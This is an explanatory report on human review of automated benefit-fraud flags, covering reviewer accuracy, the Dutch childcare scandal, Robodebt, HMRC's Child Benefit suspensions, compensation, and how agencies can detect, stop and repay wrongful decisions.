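Both results assume that the reviewer never rejects a flag that is right. To drop that assumption, let W be the number of wrong flags and T the number of right ones. Let c be the share of wrong flags that the reviewer catches, and r the share of right flags that the reviewer rejects by mistake. Then

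share of determinations that are wrongful = W(1 − c) / (W(1 − c) + T(1 − r))

| Wrong flags caught (c) | Right flags rejected (r) | Wrongful determinations | All determinations | Share wrongful | Real overpayments missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 600 | 1,000 | 60% | 0 |
| 50% | 0% | 300 | 700 | 43% | 0 |
| 90% | 0% | 60 | 460 | 13% | 0 |
| 90% | 20% | 60 | 380 | 16% | 80 |
| 50% | 50% | 300 | 500 | 60% | 200 |

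The reviewer in the last row rejects half of the right flags and half of the wrong ones. Half as many people suffer a wrongful determination, but only because the agency makes half as many determinations, and each one is as likely to be wrong as before. A review improves accuracy only to the extent that the reviewer rejects wrong flags more often than right ones.

Agencies rarely know c or r for their own staff, so planners may have to assume a figure. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors in the cases they review.

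### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration paid parents an advance towards their childcare costs and checked their entitlement later. In 2013 it introduced a risk classification model trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. The model gave applications a risk score, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand.

One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Foreign nationals living lawfully in the Netherlands could be entitled to the benefit, so the indicator did not establish whether an applicant was entitled to it. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

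Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials who checked these files had no information about why the model had given a file a high score. They therefore could not test the reason for the flag and dismiss it, and could only search the file for something wrong. Childcare files contained many details to search, because parents had to document contracts, hours and payments.

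When an official found a fault, the consequence depended on how the tax administration read the law, not on the model. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves, and the administration read the law as all or nothing. A parent who could not prove having paid the full contribution lost the whole year's benefit, and a missing signature could have the same effect. Suppose childcare cost €12,000, the benefit was €10,000, and the parent paid €1,800 of the remaining €2,000. A benefit in proportion to the €11,800 actually paid would be about €9,833, so the parent would owe €167. Under the all-or-nothing reading, the parent owed the full €10,000.

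The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld this reading until October 2019, when it ruled that parents could keep benefits in proportion to the costs they had proved they paid. Parliament had not changed the relevant provision, so the earlier severity came from both the law's text and how officials and judges read it.

Officials also did great harm without the model. In 2014 a fraud team stopped payments to hundreds of families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven, before establishing that any particular parent had done wrong. The National Ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 of these families in 2017 and called for compensation. In other cases, officials labelled parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence and then refused them affordable repayment plans.

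Taking nationality out of the model would have ended one form of discrimination, but it would not have helped the Eindhoven families, because a fraud team had selected them. A better-informed reviewer would not have been enough either, because until 2019 an official who understood the flag and found a shortfall of €200 would still have been expected to claim back the full €10,000. Reviewers can correct errors of fact, but they also need the authority to respond in proportion to the fault.

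### How officials respond to a computer's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made a decision about schoolteachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that conflicted with it. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

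In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The second, with 904, gave the same result, but participants were more willing to accept a low prediction from either source if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. In the third, 1,345 civil servants showed neither a tendency to follow the algorithm more than the expert nor this ethnic bias. It took place shortly after the childcare scandal, which the researchers suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination.

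These experiments are good evidence that officials don't defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert, but weaker evidence that they check its advice well, since people might defer too much to both.

Officials may also judge advice by whether they already agree with it. In *‘Just like I thought’*, researchers gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system, only some of which matched the officers' intuition. The officers followed the ones that matched, and explanations did not affect their trust. An officer who judges advice this way may reject a bad recommendation, but will also ignore a good one that challenges a prejudice.

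Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that human reviewers did little to remove a tool's bias. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. Participants followed a discriminatory system as often as one designed to be fair. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's team for policy experiments, the fair system reduced gender bias without eliminating it. The choice of system therefore mattered even with a person making the decision.

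*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of how wrong suggestions affect benefits staff. In it, 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food benefits. A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw suggestions that appeared to come from a chatbot, and the researchers varied the share that were correct from 53% to 100%.

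Caseworkers whose suggestions were at least 96% correct got 76% of the answers right, compared with 49% for the control group. But on easy questions, where the control group got 75% right, a wrong suggestion cut the figure to about 30%. Many of the caseworkers who answered these questions wrongly would presumably have got them right without a suggestion.

If reviewers lost that much of their ability to spot a wrong flag, they would miss 420 of the 600 wrong flags in the example above instead of 150. This is only an illustration, because these caseworkers help people apply and do not decide claims, and the comparison on easy questions used only four questions.

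The caseworkers' impressions of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. They also rejected good advice, getting only 65% of the hard questions right even when every suggestion was correct. An agency's reviewers may likewise sometimes reject correct flags.

An agency could make officials less likely to follow a wrong suggestion by changing the order in which they see information. An official could first see where the records disagree and the evidence about that disagreement, write down a provisional view, and only then see the score or recommended outcome. Unlike the Dutch officials, this official would know why the case was under review. The experiment did not test this arrangement, so an agency would have to try it on its own cases.

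### When people and algorithms do better together

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a field trial in which people did use an algorithm well. It took place at an American child protection agency, where small teams of social workers decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random share of 4,681 reported families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the child's risk of going into foster care.

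Children in those families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the agency investigated about the same share of families in both groups. The teams didn't just investigate the children with the highest scores. Notes of their discussions suggest that the score drew their attention to other information, such as how a family's circumstances had changed. The researchers also estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have alone, but this couldn't be tested because the agency could not let the algorithm decide real cases.

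The teams had most of what Dana's reviewer needs. They knew what the caller had alleged, which was information the algorithm didn't have, and they could search the family's records. They had full authority to disregard the score, and they discussed each case with colleagues. But they were deciding where to send a limited number of investigators, not whether an accusation was true. The trial shows that reviewers can add something valuable when they have information the software lacks.

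Giving officials more help does not always improve their work. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, built a system for staff who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. It suggested points to follow up and drafted questions for the claimant and the employer. Staff tried it on past claims, and quality assurance specialists judged the results.

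The staff rated the system highly, and the questions were much better than those in the historical files. But a control group in the same trial did just as well, and just as fast, without AI. An agency that relied on a satisfaction survey or a before-and-after comparison would have credited the software with an improvement that had some other cause. The system may have made different officials' work more consistent, which would be valuable because a claimant's result shouldn't depend on which official handles the case.

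### Whether oversight rules excuse bad tools

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 40 such policies and argues that they have two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies require. Second, because the policies assume people can, they make it easier for agencies to adopt tools they should have rejected, and then to blame the frontline official when something goes wrong.

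He does not think stronger wording is enough. The Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021) quotes his objection to presenting even "meaningful" human involvement as an antidote to A.I. harm. He would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

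Software applies only the distinctions its designers thought of, and claimants' circumstances do not always fit them. No one wrote a rule for a family that books flights to Portugal but stays home because someone is ill. An official who hears this by telephone can understand it at once.

Some evidence from real work also supports the reply. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused a child welfare tool to show staff some miscalculated risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. Like the teams in Grimon and Mills's trial, the staff had other information about the family.

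Green's critics are right that discretion catches errors, but it does so when the official has evidence the software lacks. An agency can find out whether its own officials have that evidence and use it, so the critics' point supports Green's demand for proof more than it undermines it. A policy that only requires a person to make the final decision doesn't establish whether they do. The Dutch case also fits the argument that human review makes a bad tool seem respectable, since manually checking every high-scoring file did nothing about the nationality indicator that had helped to select it.

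### The law on human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. National law can authorise such decisions if it protects people's rights and interests. An agency can't avoid the article by having an official approve decisions without reviewing them. European data protection regulators say in their guidelines that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

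A case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, extended the article's reach. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score predicting how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA said that it had only produced the score and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that borrowers would otherwise lack legal protection, because the lender would not know how the score was produced and the credit agency would not have to explain it.

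Benefit agencies often rely on flags from another department or a contractor, so claimants can face the same gap. The ruling concerned a probability score and a private contract, and a court might treat a simple comparison of records differently. But under the ruling's reasoning, how much the official actually relies on the output matters more than the official's formal power to depart from it.

The UK loosened its version of the rule in February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025's new rules on automated decisions came into force. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and ministers can make regulations about what counts. The Act generally permits such decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them make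 representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. These safeguards can come after the decision has taken effect.

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. Developers must build these systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Agencies that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027.

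The Act covers only AI and excludes software that merely carries out rules written by people. A program that finds everyone with no recorded return flight after 12 weeks would probably fall outside it, even if it wrongly flagged many people.

### HMRC's suspensions as a test case

To support its claim that staff decided on the travel-data suspensions, HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff followed guidance and considered other circumstances, such as a claimant asking for more time. In the first rollout, however, HMRC suspended the payment when it sent its first letter. Claimants could not have asked for more time before losing the money, so the example can only apply to later decisions.

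When staff suspended a payment, they knew why it had been flagged but had little other information, because HMRC had postponed the check against employment records. They therefore had almost no evidence to guide how they used whatever authority they had on paper.

Before the later decision on entitlement, HMRC asked the claimant for return tickets, a letter from the child's school, bank statements and a summary of medical records. The staff's review was more substantial if the claimant replied, because otherwise they had nothing new to interpret.

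How the suspensions measure up depends on the standard:

- **GDPR Article 22.** The UK's version of this article still applied during the first rollout. Staff took part in each suspension, but if the guidelines' test is whether they considered all the relevant data, they did not, because the employment records were available and they had not looked at them. HMRC could reply that a suspension is temporary and that staff made a fuller decision later. For a family that depends on the money, several weeks without it is probably still a significant effect.
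- **The SCHUFA ruling.** HMRC drew very strongly on the Home Office's matches. By the court's reasoning, the match itself could have been the decision. The ruling dates from after the UK left the EU, so British courts can take it into account but do not have to follow it.
- **The 2025 Act.** A suspension like this would be open to challenge as lacking meaningful human involvement. But HMRC could accept that description and still comply, provided that its letter told the claimant about the decision and offered a way to contest it before a person. The Act would then do little to prevent a wrongful suspension in the first place.
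- **The AI Act.** This does not bind HMRC, and the match was probably not AI. As a yardstick, its requirement of competence and training is the one HMRC most clearly missed, since HMRC had itself concluded that the temporary staff could not do the most useful check.

No court has ruled on the suspensions. They show that an agency can truthfully deny using automated decision-making even when its staff have added almost nothing to the output.

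### Signs of an empty review

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "over the loop", who reviews how the whole system performs. An auditor over the loop can measure whether the review by the person in the loop has any effect.

The rejection rate, the share of flags that reviewers turn down, is the easiest figure to obtain. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a comparison of six American systems, uses how often reviewers reject the algorithm's recommendations to judge whether oversight is merely nominal. The rate means little without an independent estimate of how many flags are wrong. If 1% of flags are wrong, a 1% rejection rate may be excellent. If 600 of 1,000 flags are wrong and reviewers reject only 50, at least 550 of the remaining 950 determinations (58%) are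 wrongful.

Although a low rejection rate can therefore prove that a review is failing, a higher rate isn't proof that it works. Reviewers who reject 300 of the 1,000 flags might have caught half of the wrong ones, which leaves 43% of determinations wrongful, or they might have rejected flags at random, which leaves 60%. Setting a target for rejections would only encourage reviewers to reject flags at random.

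Minutes per case are useful in a similar way. If HMRC had allowed ten minutes for each of the 5,240 enquiries it opened in its busiest week, the work would have taken about 870 hours, or 25 people working 35 hours each. An auditor who finds far fewer people on the rota knows that staff could not have read every file properly. Enough time is weaker evidence that they reviewed the files carefully. In Gosciak and colleagues' experiment, caseworkers spent a median of 37 seconds on a question with a suggestion and 38 seconds without one, so timing them would not have shown how far the wrong suggestions misled them.

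The most direct test is to plant flags already known to be wrong among the ordinary work and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. The agency should also plant some correct flags, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Old cases with a settled outcome are the best source, provided reviewers see only what was available when the original decision was made. A supervisor must intercept the planted cases before anyone writes to a claimant.

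If a team catches 50 of 100 planted wrong flags, its true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%. That is precise enough to distinguish the 43% reviewer in the example from the 13% one. Individuals are much harder to judge, since someone who catches 10 of 20 might have a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Managers should therefore be slow to discipline anyone over a few planted cases. Doing so would also teach staff to worry more about being tested than about making errors.

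An article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the AI Act should require tests of human oversight. It cites an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm and repeated practice. Without such tests, an agency can meet a duty to appoint competent overseers and still not know how many errors they catch.

HMRC could have run a test before its first rollout, using the around 2,000 wrong matches and similar number of right ones from its pilot. It could have given the temporary staff 100 of each, with only the information they would have when suspending a payment, and asked them which families should keep their money. Staff who could see only the travel record would have had no good way to choose.

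## Finding, stopping and repaying wrongful decisions

A reviewer who catches 90% of wrong flags still misses one in ten. An agency therefore needs a way to find out how many wrongful determinations it has made, and a plan for what to do if there are too many.

### Signals that a process is failing

A random audit, like the one HMRC could have run in September 2025, is the most reliable signal because it doesn't depend on claimants coming forward. But an audit can take weeks, so an agency also needs quicker signals, even though they are harder to interpret.

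Telephone calls are usually among the quickest signs of wrongful decisions. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC handled 132 calls about the travel-data checks in the week beginning 15 September 2025 and 1,131 in the week beginning 29 September. HMRC had expected more calls because it was opening more enquiries, but calls also rose from 4% to 13% of active enquiries. A high percentage means less when there are few cases, however. Calls had reached 10% in one week of August, when HMRC took only 85. Complaints tend to arrive later, and the problem never showed up in HMRC's complaint figures.

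Appeals are a poor measure of how often an agency is wrong. Suppose an agency raises 10,000 debts, of which 6,000 are wrongful. If 3% of the people with wrongful debts appeal, and 1% of the others do, a tribunal receives 220 appeals. If it decides them all correctly, it overturns 180. The agency can truthfully report that the tribunal overturned only 1.8% of its decisions, although 60% were wrong. The success rate among those who appealed, 82%, overstates the error rate because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Still, 180 successful appeals about the same fault would be reason enough for an audit.

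Many people with a good case never appeal. Some do not receive the letter, some no longer have their payslips, and some assume that the computer must be right.

### How Robodebt outlasted the tribunal's rulings

People could challenge a Robodebt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The first hearing was private, only the claimant attended, and the tribunal did not publish its decision. Either side could then ask for a second hearing. Both had to attend, and the tribunal usually published its decision.

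Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal's first tier questioned averaging as the basis for a debt in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114, according to a speech by the judge who headed the tribunal (Kyrou, 2024, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*). The government unlawfully claimed money from about 433,000 people, roughly 1,000 for every decision that questioned averaging.

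Terry Carney, the law professor who objected to the reversed burden of proof, made one of these rulings in March 2017, finding that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment. He had asked the department to answer specific questions of law and invited it to the hearing. It did not attend, left two questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful.

The department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge the ruling, but the department went on averaging other people's income. It did not tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases, although its duty to litigate fairly required it to. It also did not take any of the other adverse rulings to a second hearing. In May 2018, an internal recommendation against seeking a second hearing warned that it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

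Some officials who should have known about the rulings did not. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews for DHS, admitted she had never read a 2017 ruling that these debts were not legally enforceable. Nobody told the department's secretary about the adverse rulings either, although social security law required the secretary to take relevant rulings into account.

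Tribunal members did disagree about averaging, as the department said in its defence, and a first-tier ruling does not bind other members. But the department could have settled the disagreement by appealing. Murphy counted about 29 of these cases that it had lost by the end of May 2017, and he thought that heeding or appealing the rulings could have avoided the hardship that followed. The department did neither, so the disagreement continued and the department had an excuse to carry on. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the Royal Commission found this also protected DSS from bad publicity.

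### A duty to act on rulings

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that both departments identify significant tribunal rulings and alert senior officials to them. That would have helped with officials like Bundy, but the department's lawyers had read the rulings and still changed nothing.

A stronger duty would require the agency to decide within a deadline, perhaps 28 days, whether a ruling depends on one claimant's circumstances or rejects the method. If the ruling rejects the method, the agency would have to either appeal, or stop using the method and reopen the earlier cases. During an appeal, the agency would stop collecting debts that relied on the method and, in every similar case, tell the tribunal about the ruling.

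Under this duty, a mistaken ruling by one tribunal member would do little harm to a national programme. The agency could keep investigating and could still raise debts by other methods. It would only have to delay collecting some old debts, which costs the government very little. Parliament could also require a second adverse ruling before the pause takes effect. Robodebt would have easily met that condition, with 29 rulings by May 2017.

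### A procedure for stopping

Before an agency starts using an automated system, it should decide what results would make it stop. Once the system is running, managers have promised savings and can usually find an innocent explanation for a bad figure. The audit result that should make the agency stop depends on the action it is taking. If it believes that suspending payments is justified only when at least half the flags are correct, it should stop suspending them if a random audit shows that fewer than half are.

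Quicker signals, such as calls, also need thresholds. If HMRC had decided in advance to stop when calls passed 12% of active enquiries, it would have stopped after the week beginning 29 September, by which time it had opened 9,564 enquiries. Instead, it went on to suspend payments to about 14,200 more claimants, of whom about 8,500 were eligible if the overall rate applied to them. The 12% threshold is chosen with hindsight. HMRC would have had to base its threshold on the calls it received during the pilot.

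Someone also has to be responsible for acting. HMRC's internal audit found that the travel-data checks had no senior responsible owner and that staff had made key decisions without enough scrutiny. HMRC realised in mid-October that it needed to act, but its busiest week for new enquiries came after that. A named owner should be able to stop new cases the same day, without first proving what went wrong.

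Pausing the enquiries unnecessarily would have cost HMRC little. If it had delayed 5,000 enquiries by a month and 38% of the claimants had been ineligible, it would have paid those ineligible claimants about £320,000 in that time, at £170 per family.

The agency then has to stop collecting the debts. The Royal Commission recommended that Services Australia generally not pursue a debt while the person is disputing it. Once the method itself is in doubt, the agency should also stop pursuing people who haven't disputed their debts, since most of them won't know anything is wrong. It should stop seizing tax refunds and adding interest, and recall any debts passed to collectors.

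Next, the agency should review every case it decided by the same method. If the method can't prove a debt, as with averaging, the agency can cancel the debts without investigating each one. A travel match is sometimes right, so staff have to check each case, starting with information the agency already holds. HMRC restored payments to 5,327 people this way. The work is much easier if each file shows which method produced the decision. Murphy describes a "huge Commonwealth program" just to identify the Robodebts that the government had to withdraw.

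Finally, the agency should return the money without waiting for people to apply for a refund. It knows whom it charged and how much it took, and people who never understood the debt are unlikely to apply.

### Whether early detection limits harm

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Child Benefit checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | July 2015, after a pilot | October 2013 | August 2025 |
| First clear warning | Legal advice in late 2014; Carney's ruling in March 2017 | Appeal judges notice a problem by spring 2014 | Calls rise in early October 2025 |
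| Stop | November 2019 | August 2015 | End of October 2025 |
| Cases reopened | Government withdrew the averaged debts of about 433,000 people | State reviewed about 62,800 fraud findings | HMRC reviewed 23,794 suspensions |
| Money returned | About $751 million in promised refunds, then settlements of $112 million and up to $475 million | $20 million class settlement | Backdated benefit, plus £3,200 in compensation |

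HMRC stopped about four weeks after the warning. Michigan took around 16 months, and Robodebt continued for 32 months after Carney's ruling. HMRC also wrongly affected far fewer people, about 14,400, compared with roughly 44,000 wrongful fraud findings in Michigan and 433,000 people under Robodebt.

HMRC's total was low because its first rollout lasted only three months, not because its process was more accurate. It suspended payments to about 4,800 eligible claimants a month, compared with 2,000 wrongful findings a month under MiDAS and about 8,200 people a month under Robodebt. These rates count very different harms, and HMRC had only about 14,700 more matches waiting when it stopped, but a few more months at October's pace could have affected many more families.

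Robodebt shows that an early warning and a pause are not enough. The government was warned before the scheme began. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, DHS halted the online system in January 2017 after public criticism, to make improvements, and resumed it after the Ombudsman's favourable report in April. DHS had worked on how people experienced the system but left averaging in place. By late January the online version had produced averaged debts for 99,404 people, so most of the 433,000 probably came later.

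### Robodebt refunds and settlements

The government withdrew $1.763 billion in debts calculated from averaged income and promised to return the $751 million it had collected. It had refunded $707.9 million by the time the class action settled.

The first settlement, which Murphy approved in 2021, added $112 million, including $8.4 million in legal costs for the case. It mainly compensated people for the time they had gone without their money, using a formula based on the amount taken and how long the government had held it. About 394,000 people qualified, and the average after legal costs was about $260 each, before the cost of distributing the money.

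The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen in 2021. In September 2024, two class members applied to appeal against the settlement. They wanted to claim misfeasance in public office, which would have required proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully and would probably cause harm, or were recklessly indifferent to both. The parties reached a new settlement in 2025, so no court tried this claim.

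*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) sets out the terms of the settlement, which Beach approved as the judge on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to $475 million in compensation, $13.5 million in legal costs and up to $60 million to run the scheme. Most eligible people can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment.

| What happened to the person | Fixed payment |
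|---|---|
| The government collected money for a debt based wholly on averaging, or collected more than the person owed on recalculation | $1,750, with no evidence needed |
| The government raised an averaged debt but collected nothing, or collected no more than the recalculated debt | $1,000, if the person shows that the averaged debt caused them loss |
| The government calculated the debt from income information the person supplied, without averaging | Nothing |

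An individual assessment can lead to a larger payment, covering financial loss, up to $50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness, up to $20,000 for some other harm, and uncapped aggravated damages. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death.

Many people will wait a long time. Services Australia expects fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028, according to its page *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026. The money is tax-free, according to the page, and people on benefits need not report it as income, although they must still report changes in their bank balances. In September, AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported plans for legislation to exempt the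 payments from tax and income tests.

The court also awarded $35 million of the compensation to the company that helped fund the appeal. The company is now challenging that amount in a higher court, according to *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026).

About 125,000 people registered for the new settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). That is less than a third of the 394,000 who qualified for the first one, when the government used its own records to work out who was entitled. Some people must give evidence because the government's files don't show whether a debt made them ill. But the $1,750 payment needs no evidence, so the government could have paid it automatically. Paying it to all 394,000 would have cost about $690 million, more than the whole compensation fund, so the fund could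 afford payments that high only because many people didn't register. Any compensation money left at the end goes back to the government.

The New Daily also reports that Robodebt cost the government more than $2.4 billion. That figure appears to be the sum of the two settlements and the $1.763 billion in withdrawn debts, about $1 billion of which the government had never collected. Refunds and settlements total about $1.4 billion.

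### Compensation in Michigan and the UK

The $20 million *Bauserman* settlement over MiDAS came to about $450 for each of the agency's roughly 44,000 wrongful fraud findings, before legal fees. Patti Jo Cahoo's penalty alone had been $28,380. The $450 average is only a rough guide to what people received, because not everyone with a wrongful finding was entitled to a share.

HMRC paid very little compensation on top of the backdated benefit. By April 2026 it had given a total of £3,200 to 51 claimants, an average of about £63 each. These claimants were roughly one in 280 of the eligible people whose payments it had suspended. A flat payment of £25 to everyone whose payments it had wrongly suspended would have reached the rest. This would have cost about £360,000, compared with HMRC's estimated savings of £60 million from the first rollout.

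### What Operation Myrtleford found

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in March 2026. It found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, had intentionally misled DSS officials in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and Serena Wilson of DSS had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation. It found no corrupt conduct by Scott Morrison, former DHS secretary Kathryn Campbell, Catherine Halbert or Annette Musolino.

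The commission made these findings on the balance of probabilities, but prosecutors would have to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. It did not refer either person for prosecution, because key admissions made during its investigation could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient. It also made no new recommendations, because the government had already changed the budget process and how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

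The finding about Wilson helps explain the Ombudsman's favourable report, after which the scheme resumed in 2017. The department was able to ignore the tribunal rulings for years without anyone having to lie about them. Neither corruption finding concerns those rulings, since the investigation covered only certain events in 2015, 2017 and 2018.

### Supervision from outside the agency

The Royal Commission wanted a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. Agencies would have to explain in plain language that they use automation, give people a clear way to challenge decisions, and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. An expert who saw that Robodebt divided yearly income by 26 could have spotted the problem without examining individual cases. The Royal Commission also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical faults,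 fairness and ease of use.

The Australian Government says it accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. But these two were only to "consider" a new law and an audit body, and as of October 2026 Australia does not appear to have created either. From 10 December 2026, a narrower change to the Privacy Act will require agencies to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions they automate.

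Australia has done more about ignored rulings. The Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024 replaced the old tribunal, and Kyrou set out its five main safeguards while it was still a bill:

- The tribunal's president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems that it finds in its cases.
- A senior panel can decide important questions, and other members must take its rulings into account in similar cases.
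- The tribunal can make an agency attend a hearing.
- It must publish decisions that its president thinks involve a significant conclusion of law.
- The Administrative Review Council, which the government stopped funding in 2015-16, returns to look for systemic problems across government.

The council is already at work, and the Administrative Review Council's *Social Security Issues Paper* examines how people challenge benefit decisions.

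Kyrou believes that, with these powers, the tribunal would have taken action on Robodebt by March 2017. That is plausible, because the department could no longer have relied on secrecy or stayed away from the hearing. But he accepts that the department could have avoided a senior panel ruling by offering to settle. The panel's rulings also do not strictly bind other members. The tribunal still hears only from people who appeal, so Australia would benefit from an audit body that checked a random sample of all decisions.

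### Cancelled payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or fail to meet other conditions of their benefit. In August 2025, the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the government had cancelled 964 people's payments between April 2022 and July 2024 without the consideration the law required. Parliament had given officials a choice about whether to cancel, but the automated process continued to treat cancellation as compulsory.

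A random audit could easily have missed this, because auditors who checked only whether each person had missed the appointments might have marked most of the cancellations as correct. People who knew they had missed appointments, but not that the law had changed, also had little reason to appeal. The agency would have found the fault by comparing its software with the law after each amendment. The cancellations continued throughout the Robodebt Royal Commission, so even intense public attention to one unlawful system did not lead officials to find a similar problem in another.

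### New Zealand's wrongful suspensions

In 2025, New Zealand's government rushed a law through Parliament that required people on several benefits to confirm their circumstances at least once every 52 weeks. The Ministry of Social Development used automation to tell them when to do so. It had expected more people to reply online, but many used paper forms, and in 2026 staff could not keep up. The ministry then wrongly suspended payments to some people who had replied, the Otago Daily Times reports.

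The law also mistakenly covered the Winter Energy Payment, and thousands of pensioners missed out on it. The mistake was in the legislation, so better software could not have corrected it.

Even a modest shortage of staff can cause wrongful suspensions. Suppose an agency receives 6,000 paper forms a week and can process 4,000. After four weeks, 8,000 forms are waiting, or two weeks' work. Anyone whose form arrives less than two weeks before the deadline will lose their payment, even though they replied on time. A sensible stopping rule would suspend nobody while unopened forms remained, and would send fewer reminders until staff caught up.

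Ricardo Menéndez March, a Green MP, blamed an automated system that sent out notices without enough people to handle the replies. The prime minister had told Parliament there were no wrongful cancellations. The social development minister first gave a similar answer, then said delays had "possibly" cut some benefits. The ministry apologised and repaid the people affected, but it could not say how many there were or how long they had gone without money, because that information was only in their individual files.

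## Verifying risk scores and AI checks of case files

Robodebt, MiDAS and HMRC's travel checks flagged people using short rules, such as no recorded return within 12 weeks. Agencies are now buying tools that flag cases based on patterns in past investigations, or that use a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to read the claimant's file. An official still has to verify each flag, but some flags give the official much more to verify than others.

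### What a reviewer can check

To build a risk score, analysts collect old cases in which officials recorded whether there was an error. Software then finds which combinations of features, such as household size, income and rent, were associated with errors. It scores each new case by how closely it resembles the old cases with errors, and the agency investigates the cases with the highest scores.

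Suppose Dana Hale's case scores 0.7 because 70% of past claimants with a similar household and work history had an error in their claim. Her score would be the same whether or not she worked between 8 and 21 March, since the model has no data on that fortnight. Everyone with the same features gets the same score, including the 30% whom the agency paid correctly. The score may be a good reason to open Dana's file before others, but it isn't evidence of anything she did.

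An official can check whether the software used the right rent and household size, but then has to search the file without knowing what might be wrong. The agency can also test the model as a whole by checking whether about 70% of the cases that score 0.7 contain errors. Even if they do, the test doesn't show whether Dana's case contains one.

A language model can compare the documents in a case file with the caseworker's entries and calculations and point out discrepancies. It might report that a payslip shows £460 but the caseworker entered £640. A reviewer can then open the payslip and see within a minute whether the caseworker entered the wrong figure or the model misread it.

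An AI check of a case file covers only what is in the file. It can't find a job that the claimant never mentioned, whereas a risk score might flag the case because similar claimants had hidden income. Someone still has to investigate a real discrepancy, because comparing two documents may not show which is right.

### How past investigations shape a score

An agency usually knows the outcomes only of the cases it chose to investigate, and that choice can distort its risk scores. Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 10,000 claimants, and 5% of the claims in each contain an error. Officials have long suspected North, so they investigate 2,000 randomly chosen claims there and only 500 in South. They find 100 errors in North and 25 in South.

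If analysts treat every uninvestigated claim as correct, the error rate appears to be 1% in North and 0.25% in South. The model will rate people in North as four times as risky as people in South, although their real risk is the same. The agency will then investigate more people in North and find more errors there, which will seem to confirm the score.

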